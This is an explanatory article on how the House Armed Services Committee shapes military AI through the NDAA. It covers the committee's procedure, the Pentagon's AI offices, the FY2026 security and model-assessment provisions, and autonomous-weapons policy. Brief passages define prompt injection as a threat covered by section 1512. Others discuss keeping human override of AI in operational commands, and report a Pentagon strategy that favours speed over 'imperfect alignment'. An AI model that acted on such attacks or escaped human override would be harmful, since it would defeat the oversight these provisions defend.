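# The House Armed Services Committee and AI provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act

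## The committee, the annual defense bill and how oversight works

The House Armed Services Committee (HASC) oversees the US armed forces and the Department of Defense. Each year it drafts the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending but does not provide the money. The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) drafts its own version, and the two must be reconciled into a single text before any provision can become law. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, and since 2018 it has included much of its AI legislation in the act.

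House rules give the committee jurisdiction over the Pentagon generally, military research and development, and the military uses of nuclear energy. Other committees have jurisdiction over export controls, commerce and consumer protection, which matters when members want to use the defense bill to pass AI legislation unrelated to the military.

The committee divides its work among seven subcommittees. AI falls mainly to the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, known as CITI. In 2026 its chairman was Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, and its senior Democrat was Ro Khanna of California. The subcommittee has had its current name since 2023. In 2021 and 2022 it was the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, and before that a subcommittee on intelligence and emerging threats handled AI.

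### Who leads the committee

Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, has chaired HASC since 2023, after two years as ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). House Republicans limit members to a combined six years as a committee's chair or ranking member. A member who wants to stay longer needs a waiver from the party's Steering Committee and then a secret-ballot vote of all House Republicans. Earlier in 2026 Rogers planned to ask for a waiver, but by November he had changed his mind. *Mike Rogers will not 'pursue a waiver' to remain ranking Republican* (Yaffee, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't want the position."

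Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and Adam Smith of Washington, the ranking member, will chair the committee from January 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Smith also chaired it from 2019 to 2023. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, will lead the Senate Armed Services Committee. Trent Kelly of Mississippi and Rob Wittman of Virginia were already campaigning before the election to succeed Rogers as the House committee's top Republican, NOTUS reported, a post that will now be ranking member rather than chair. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Ronny Jackson of Texas was considering a run.

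### How a provision becomes law

The bill for fiscal year 2027 (which began on 1 October 2026) is H.R. 8800, and its path is fairly typical. Each subcommittee first drafts the part of the bill that covers its subjects, called a print. The chairman then releases a full draft, called the chairman's mark. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* has all seven prints alongside the mark, which Rogers and Smith released together on 26 May 2026. A provision on military AI would most naturally start in the CITI print, though any member of the committee can offer one later as an amendment.

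That chance came on 4 June at the markup, the meeting at which members amend the draft and vote on it. The markup lasted 14 hours and covered more than 900 amendments. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* reports that the committee approved many of them "en bloc", in large packages, without discussion. Several concerned autonomous systems. One moved $62 million from a tanker aircraft program to the Army for autonomous resupply vessels. Another took $60 million from the Navy's account for uncrewed surface vessels to pay for hypersonic testing. A third required the Air Force to plan a competitive experiment with autonomous replacements for the A-10 attack aircraft. Approving amendments in packages makes it harder to follow what Congress does about military AI, because a change can enter the bill without any member discussing it in public.

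Members also lost amendments without a vote on their merits. The chair ruled some Democratic proposals out of order, usually because their subject belonged to another committee, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee then approved the bill 44-12, and Democrats cast all 12 votes against it.

From there a defense bill goes to the House Rules Committee, which decides which further amendments the full House may consider before the bill goes to a floor vote. The House passed H.R. 8800 by 216-212 on 22 July, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Most Democrats on the Armed Services Committee had supported the bill seven weeks earlier, in June. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) praised it for writing into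 law more than 65 of the Trump administration's executive orders and legislative proposals, which suggests one reason Democrats were reluctant to support it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a separate bill, S. 4784, with its own section numbers. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the two bills in July and found the House more favorable to industry and the Senate more willing to impose reporting requirements and conditions. The Senate bill had over a dozen provisions on AI. It would let the White House and the Pentagon set up a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, the first combatant command organized around a technology. Field lists no House counterpart.

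The last stage is negotiation. In recent years the leaders of the two committees and their staffs have usually settled the differences in private, and each chamber has then voted on the merged text. Lobbyists write to these leaders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent on 6 October, is addressed to Rogers, Smith, Reed and SASC's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker. Provisions can be dropped at this stage even when a chamber has voted for them. According to Roll Call, the House version of the fiscal 2026 bill would have removed Confederate-linked names from Army bases, but the final act did not. The committee voted 29-27 to include the idea again in the 2027 bill.

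As of early December 2026, the negotiators had not published an agreed text. Neither 2027 bill is law, and if this Congress does not finish before the next one convenes in January, both bills lapse and Smith's committee starts again.

An amendment unrelated to AI shows how easily the stages can be confused. The Trump administration, acting on its own authority, calls the Pentagon the Department of War, and its officials use that title in testimony. At the June markup, HASC voted 29-27 to put the name into law, but this was only one committee's approval of one chamber's bill, and the legal name remains the Department of Defense. Claims that Congress has "required" or "banned" something in military AI often need to be checked in the same way, to see whether they describe executive action, a committee vote or enacted law.

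### Authorizing, appropriating and asking

The NDAA does not itself fund defense programs. The chairman's mark endorsed about $1.15 trillion for them, but Congress still has to appropriate the money in separate legislation, according to Roll Call. The appropriations committees write that legislation. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, provides that "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury", then lists accounts with exact dollar amounts, including $56,052,343,000 for the Army's uniformed personnel.

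The two kinds of bill also follow separate schedules. McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that three of the four House and Senate committees involved had marked up their spending plans by August. The Senate appropriators' draft is dated 15 November. The extra $62 million for autonomous resupply vessels is permission and a statement of priority, but the Army can spend it only if the appropriators provide it. The NDAA also influences appropriations. The summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* presents its 3.6 percent military pay raise as consistent with the Senate's NDAA.

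Bill text binds the Pentagon once Congress enacts it. Each armed services committee also publishes a report with its bill, which contains directive report language. These are instructions, usually for a briefing or a study by some date, that are not law. The Pentagon normally follows them because its officials have to ask the same committee for authority and money the next year. Directive report language doesn't need the other chamber's agreement or the president's signature, and a member who can't get the votes to restrict an AI system can often get a briefing on it.

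Briefing requirements are easy to impose but weak, because they oblige the Pentagon only to explain itself. Field finds that both committees raise concerns throughout the "Items of Special Interest" and "Other Matters" sections, including that the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers Congress gave it. When the committees lose patience, they write penalties into the bill text. The Senate's 2027 bill, for example, would limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives, a sanction that seems petty but is probably effective.

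### Oversight of military AI, 2020 to 2026

HASC also works on AI outside legislation, through inquiries and hearings. Its most ambitious inquiry was the Future of Defense Task Force, led by Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. In its September 2020 report, the task force described AI as a race with China that the United States had to win, and took the Manhattan Project as its model. It recommended that every major weapons program evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving funds, and called for a global treaty on AI similar to the Geneva Conventions. These recommendations are somewhat in tension, because the first encourages autonomy in every major weapons program while the second seeks limits that rivals would also have to accept.

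None of this was binding. Moulton later sat on the CITI subcommittee and then became the senior Democrat on Strategic Forces, the subcommittee for nuclear weapons, where he could press both themes. He gave up his seat to run for the Senate, lost, and will leave the House in January 2027.

The race with China still framed the discussion when CITI held a hearing on AI in combat on 18 July 2023. In the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), the chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, opens by saying that AI might make war more destructive, might reduce the danger to American troops by keeping them out of the fight, or might go "beyond our ability to control". He said he was certain only that the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead in AI for repression at home and export that model abroad.

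The witnesses spent little time on the third possibility in their opening statements. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labeling company Scale AI, said that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government. Khanna had just put the ratio at almost ten, measured as a share of the military budget. Both figures can be roughly right because China's military budget is much smaller, but neither man gave a source in those remarks. Wang also said that the Pentagon wastes most of the more than 22 terabytes of data it produces each day, and that it had started no new pathfinder project since Project Maven, the 2017 effort to have software pick out objects in drone video. The proposed remedies were more investment, better data, more testing of models, new pathfinder projects and a trained workforce. Scale sold data preparation and model evaluation to the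 government, so it stood to benefit from some of these remedies, though that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, focused more on whether the United States or China was ahead in AI. Kitchen said that a year earlier the United States had led on algorithms, China had led on data, and neither had clearly led on hardware. Large language models had since shifted the contest in America's favor, Kitchen said, partly because so much of their training data comes from the open internet and partly because censorship may degrade the data China collects. Kitchen wanted Congress to go beyond chip controls and limit Chinese cloud services, and stressed the risks of mass-produced fake media and automated cyberattacks.

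Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, was the only panelist to discuss at length how AI systems could go wrong. Mahmoudian said that builders had often treated ethics as an afterthought, and that some well-meant systems had harmed the people they were supposed to help. But Mahmoudian also wanted the military to adopt AI faster and train personnel at every level in AI ethics. No one on the panel argued for restraint, and no one represented the Pentagon. C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023), which covered the session, presented the Pentagon's slow purchasing as the obstacle.

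Six weeks later, in August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks responded to that complaint by announcing the Replicator initiative, under which the military would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, in several domains, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks said at first that it would need no new money that year. The program was difficult to oversee because it had no line in the budget request, which left the committee little to examine, and because the Pentagon kept many of the chosen systems secret. It cost about $500 million a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025. By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, far short of its target, and it handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Replicator did show that the Pentagon could buy drones faster than its normal process allows.

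CITI held more hearings on AI, including *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2024) in March 2024. House Armed Services Committee listings for 2025 include one on the Pentagon's information technology and AI "posture", the committee's word for a yearly review of where a program stands. *Military Innovation Hearing*, Rev's transcript of the 14 May 2026 review, records Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, describing the campaign against Iran. Maven had by then grown from a video-analysis project into the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control program used at every combatant command. Stanley said that with it and a companion data platform, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that tasks which once took days now took seconds.

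That is about 340 targets a day. Stanley's opening statement included no figure for how often the targets were wrong, and Bacon and Khanna did not raise the question in their opening remarks. Bacon's first question to the witnesses was which accomplishments had most directly improved combat capability.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had drawn 1.4 million of a possible 3 million users in five months, compared with 80,000 people using AI across the department before. Those users had entered 69 million prompts, or about 50 each and ten a month, so the platform reached many people, but typical use was light. Michael also reported agreements with nearly all the leading American AI companies to put their models on classified networks.

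Owen West, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which had run Replicator, discussed a newer program called Drone Dominance. The program uses advance purchase commitments, in which companies build products because the Pentagon has promised to buy them.

Much of what the members heard about that day had already happened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved Stanley's and West's offices under Michael four months earlier, without waiting for a new NDAA, and Bacon asked how the change was going. Khanna said that holding such conversations once a year "seems inadequate" to the pace of the technology.

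Smith may hold hearings more often. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (4 November 2026) puts oversight of the Pentagon first and asks for more public testimony from senior officials. Smith also wants to bring back a subcommittee on oversight and investigations. The statement's list of topics does not include AI, but it does include the Iran war and the Pentagon's contracts with private companies, either of which could lead investigators to Maven and its suppliers.

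## What the acts require of the Pentagon's AI offices and models

The Pentagon set up both of its main AI offices by internal memo, and Congress used the NDAA to give them duties, reporting lines and purchasing authority. Since 2023 Congress has also regulated how the Pentagon tests AI models, how contractors secure them and which ones the department may not use.

### The first office and section 238

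Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in a memo dated 27 June 2018. The fiscal 2019 NDAA became law almost seven weeks later, on 13 August. Some official accounts reverse this order, including the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), which states that the Pentagon established the center "pursuant to" the act. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer responsible for the center, was more careful when he told a House Armed Services subcommittee in December 2018 that the center's founding had "dovetailed" with the law (Deasy, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, 2018).

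The memo gave the center little power. The military services had to coordinate with it on AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), and its first assignment was Project Maven, which was already under way. Deasy told the subcommittee that coordination did not give the center control over how the services ran or funded their projects. Shanahan's memo also gave no clear role in the center to the under secretary for research and engineering, a much more prominent advocate of military AI than Deasy. Seven years later, the research and engineering office took over the whole enterprise.

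Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act gave the secretary of defense a year to designate a senior official to coordinate work on AI, as Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) explains. It also called for a strategic plan to move the technology into operational use. Because the act gave the coordinating role to an official of the secretary's choosing, the Pentagon remained free to rearrange the offices under that official.

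Section 238 also defined AI, in five overlapping parts. One covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data. Another covers systems that solve tasks requiring humanlike perception or planning. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces the other three, which cover systems designed to think or act like a human, techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally. A system needs to fit only one part, so the definition covers a lot of ordinary software. Congress still uses it. In the fiscal 2026 act, three of the main AI sections refer back to section 238, a fourth uses the definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and a fifth combines the two.

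### The commission and its recommendations

Section 1051 of the same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body with 15 members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had founded Project Maven, was vice chair. The bill allowed 180 days for a first report, according to C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018). The report would have been due in February 2019, but the commissioners did not hold their first full meeting until March.

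The commission had been sending Congress recommendations for a year before it published its final report in March 2021, and many came with draft bill text that made them easy to put in an NDAA. The commission wanted the JAIC's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. Congress came close in section 232 of the fiscal 2021 act, which had the director report to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer.

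The commission also wanted the Pentagon's top leaders to sit on a steering committee for emerging technology. Section 236 of the fiscal 2021 act allowed the secretary to set one up but did not require it. A third recommendation was for data, computing and software tools that all the services could share, and section 1531 of the fiscal 2022 act required a plan for them.

Section 808 of the fiscal 2021 act let the JAIC's director sign up to $75 million in contracts a year. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief delegated the authority on 31 August, five months before the JAIC ceased to be a separate office.

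### The CDAO

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the JAIC's successor on 8 December 2021. Her two memos, in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) from 1 February 2022 and made the new office the successor to the JAIC under section 238, without the need for a new law.

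The fiscal 2020 act did constrain Hicks, because it required the Pentagon's chief data officer to report through the chief information officer. She could move the chief data officer's staff into the new office, but she had to ask for draft legislation to change the reporting line. By November 2024 the CDAO also held the chief data officer's post, according to the office's charter, *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (Department of Defense, 2024). The charter still based the CDAO's purchasing power on section 808, which Congress had written for the JAIC. A deputy secretary can create an AI office, but its authority to buy things, or any exemption from another statute, has to come from Congress.

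Reporting lines have been less durable. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under the under secretary for research and engineering, also by memo. The office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) presented the change as a way to speed up adoption. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion" and quoted the JAIC's first director, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who thought it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority.

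Shanahan's prediction looks wrong so far, given how hard the Pentagon has pushed AI since. But the move shows how little Congress had settled by putting the JAIC under the deputy secretary. The Defense Innovation Unit is a similar case. In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress directed the unit's director to report to the secretary "without intervening authority", yet Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, described the unit as "realigned" under research and engineering. The formal reporting line may still be intact, though it's hard to see what difference that makes day to day.

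*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have section 238 name the CDAO as the leader of the department's AI coordination. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, submitted it for the House floor, but it is not law.

### From offices to models

In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study how the Pentagon should use generative AI, models that produce text, images or code. Section 1544 of the fiscal 2024 act, which Congress passed that December, required department-wide plans and strategies for AI, including one for generative AI. Other provisions called for a bug bounty program to pay outsiders who find flaws in the large general-purpose models the Pentagon was adopting, and for a prize competition on detecting and watermarking AI-generated media.

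The Pentagon did some of the most concrete testing of this period on its own authority. In a red-teaming pilot run by the CDAO, more than 200 people tested chatbots for use in military medicine by deliberately trying to make them fail. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to results the CDAO announced in January 2025.

*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the fiscal 2025 act wrote the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law. The act also required a roadmap for high-performance computing. Most of these provisions called for a plan, a study or an exercise. They did not set a general standard that a model had to meet before soldiers used it.

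### The fiscal 2026 act

The act of December 2025 went further. It has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization.

Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to have a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. It grew out of a section with the same title in the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee print. The policy must address attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and stealing a model by querying it repeatedly, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

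Section 1513 requires the secretary to write a security framework for AI the department acquires and then change the procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) includes source code, training data and model weights among the things they must protect. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. For the most capable systems, the strictest rules must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, which would be a demanding standard for a commercial AI lab.

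Two features weaken this. The secretary must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and may tailor the rules accordingly. The section sets a deadline only for a status update, not for finishing the framework or changing the procurement rules.

Section 1533 creates a cross-functional team, led by the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. It is due by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a system is major only if it meets a threshold of 500 users a year, is part of or materially affects an information system whose compromise would do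 serious harm, and supports military operations or the department's other work. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt.

Such a framework is needed. Michael offered the XVIII Airborne Corps as an example of what GenAI.mil can do. A corps-level operations order normally takes six to nine months to write and runs to more than 2,000 pages. Nine writers using the platform produced one for an exercise in six weeks. The testimony on this example includes no measure of the order's quality.

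Section 1535 requires an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the services. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). An earlier bill, *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), would have put AGI in the committee's name. The act does not define AGI, although Kraus found that an earlier version of the NDAA had described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks".

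AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the steering committee to forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries will do with it, and devise guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical. The steering committee must also assess whether humans will be able to override AI in operational commands. Its members must meet every three months and report by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report.

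Section 1532's ban on Chinese models is narrower than many descriptions of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a prohibition on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* bans outright only AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. For other companies based in or controlled from adversary countries, such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, the secretary is only required to "consider" guidance. Contractors may not use the banned models in work on a Pentagon contract, but the section doesn't stop them from using the models elsewhere. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, intelligence work or critical missions, and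 the section does not require telling Congress about them.

### Deadlines and whether mandates work

These are the act's main deadlines for AI models and offices.

| Deadline | Requirement | Whom the Pentagon must tell |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | Removal of DeepSeek and High Flyer AI (section 1532) | No one |
| 1 April 2026 | Steering Committee in place (section 1535) | No one |
| 1 April 2026 | Task force on AI sandboxes, isolated systems for training and experiments (section 1534) | Congress, in a briefing by 1 August |
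| 1 June 2026 | Model assessment team in place (section 1533) | Congress, within 30 days of completion |
| 16 June 2026 | AI cybersecurity policy (section 1512) | Congress, in a related report by 31 August |
| 16 June 2026 | Status update on contractor security (section 1513) | Congress |
| 31 January 2027 | Report on advanced AI and AGI (section 1535) | Congress and the public |
| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework (section 1533) | Congress, within 30 days of completion |
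| 1 January 2028 | Assessment of major AI systems (section 1533) | Congress, within 30 days of completion |

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether the Pentagon met the 2026 dates. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Steering Committee existed or had met. They did not take this as proof of failure, since the Pentagon didn't have to announce the committee or its meetings. The same is true of the assessment team and the security policy. Members of the armed services committees might know more, but the first document in the table that the public is entitled to see is the report due in January.

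Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the Steering Committee will accomplish much unless someone pushes it. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Its members have other full-time jobs and can delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies the statute without addressing the hard disagreements. If the committee started on time and met only as often as the law requires, it would have met three or four times by the report's due date.

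They object to section 1533 partly because Congress did not define "governance structures" or "use case-based risk", which makes it difficult to say whether the Pentagon has complied. The framework is due 18 months after enactment and the first required assessments seven months later, while AI companies release new models many times a year. The 500-user threshold may also exclude the systems that most need assessment, because the most powerful models could be available only to a few people doing highly consequential work. This last objection seems the strongest because a targeting tool with 40 users could do more harm than a chatbot with a million, although the number of users is a reasonable way to rank office software by importance.

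The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026. In June President Trump ordered Hegseth to revise procurement within 120 days so that the department could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues saw no clear plan for coordinating the procurement changes with the framework.

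The Pentagon's leaders also disagree with part of what Congress asked for. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it creates a "Barrier Removal Board". Kraus thinks the department may apply the assessment framework less cautiously than its text suggests, though he sees agreement on cybersecurity. Section 1513's instruction to weigh security against speed gives the secretary a legal way to favor speed.

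There are some reasons to hope the Steering Committee will be effective. The Pentagon has used senior committees before to get action on software modernization and autonomous systems. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, who had co-led HASC's Future of Defense Task Force, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the Steering Committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep it a Pentagon priority. The committee also lasts until the end of 2027, which leaves 11 months after the report to act on its findings.

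They also praise the briefings that section 1533 requires within 30 days after each milestone. This requirement may be weaker than it looks, because the 30 days start when the Pentagon completes the step rather than at the deadline. Read literally, the section requires no briefing if the Pentagon never forms a team. A fixed date for each briefing would have been better.

### Two House proposals for 2027

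The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 subcommittee print, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains one proposal for learning from AI failures and another for deploying models faster, neither of which is law.

Section 1501 would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would be an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

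1. causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
2. operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
3. materially degrades the performance or reliability of a mission, in real use or realistic testing;
4. behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The second part would count a breach of approved limits even if nobody was hurt. The fourth covers near misses, which aviation safety programs also collect because they are much more common than crashes. Service members, civilian employees and contractors could report in good faith without retaliation. For the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would need a written plan and proof that any fixes were in place before it kept using the system. The section has no user threshold, so it would cover the small and experimental systems that section 1533 leaves out. Its main weakness is that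 it requires "prompt" reporting without setting a deadline.

Section 1512 of the House bill, which is separate from the 2026 cybersecurity provision of the same number, would direct the CDAO to build a process for getting AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth's January strategy had already set that target, so Congress would again be writing into law something the Pentagon had started. The 30-day target is an objective, with no penalty for missing it. The process would have to include adversarial testing, a supply chain check and a registry that tracks each model's versions and performance, and it would have to comply with existing testing rules.

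The two proposals could work together, with quick deployment followed by systematic reporting of what goes wrong. But the deployment section lists the earlier provisions it must fit with. That list includes the 2026 security requirements and omits section 1533's assessment framework. If the House text becomes law and the current schedule doesn't change, the Pentagon would still be deciding how to assess new models when it began trying to deploy them within 30 days.

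## Human control of autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Neither federal law nor Pentagon policy bans weapons that choose their own targets. The main rules for them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, revised in January 2023 and can change without congressional approval. For three years the NDAA only required the department to report on how it used the directive. In 2026 both armed services committees tried to shape the directive's content, and the Senate committee also voted to forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but none of these proposals is law.

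### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons, including "fire and forget" missiles that steer themselves after launch, attack only targets that a person has selected. Supervised systems attack on their own while an operator watches and can stop them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that these categories depend mainly on what the operator does, not on how advanced the software is.

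All of these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to control each shot, although people often read it that way. Suppose a commander knows that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, and launches a drone programmed to attack warships there for the next two hours. The drone selects which ship to attack and when, without further human approval. The commander has still exercised judgment by deciding that the weapon suits this place and this enemy and that using it would be lawful. The same launch in a crowded shipping lane might well not meet the requirement.

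The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 white paper, the US government explained that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the different functions of a single weapon. This flexibility lets one policy cover very different systems, but also makes it hard to show that any particular system violates the policy.

A weapon must also work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or get an operator's input. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, the Pentagon must test it again.

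Covered weapons also need approval at two points, in a review conducted entirely by senior Pentagon officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all agree. Before fielding, the first two must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

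The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion has become the most important, because much of the AI that US forces used in the Iran war helped people choose targets and did not fire at anything.

### Three years of reporting requirements

Congress passed the fiscal 2024 act four months after the Pentagon announced Replicator. Section 251 of the act requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the report must include systems that received a waiver.

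Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It has to be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

Congress moved from asking about changes in policy to asking about individual exceptions, but it still can't block one. The committees may not learn of a waiver until a month after the deputy secretary signs it. The strikes on Iran that Stanley described to HASC took 38 days, so a waiver granted at the start could have been in effect for most of the campaign before Congress heard about it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also doesn't have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than estimated, and they suggest an amendment to require one.

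The public knows much less. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon.

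### Why the issue sharpened in 2026

US forces used Claude, an Anthropic AI model, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the raid led to tension over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted contract terms that permitted "all lawful use". Anthropic refused, saying its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to Townhall's *The Curse of Being a Historian* (2026).

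The dispute showed how much depends on the directive. No statute bans autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" can include them, and the department can rewrite its own policy. A company that wants a firmer limit has to put it in a contract. The Pentagon reasonably objects that this would let a supplier set military policy, but Congress could set the limit instead.

The war with Iran raised the separate problem of AI that plans attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says the department used AI heavily for strike planning. He says planners had gone from asking the software how to destroy a given target to asking it what to attack and which weapons to use. A human planning team has some built-in checks because its members have different expertise. The reasons behind an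 AI system's plan can be almost impossible to recover.

One missile strike during the war hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed the Maven Smart System and the officials behind it much more than Claude. Baker argued that Maven had used outdated information, since the school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

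If Baker is right, stricter rules for autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike. Maven is not itself a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, and a missile fired at a target that an officer has approved is at most semi-autonomous. An article in Just Security argues more broadly that autonomous weapons are only one of the military uses of AI that can harm civilians.

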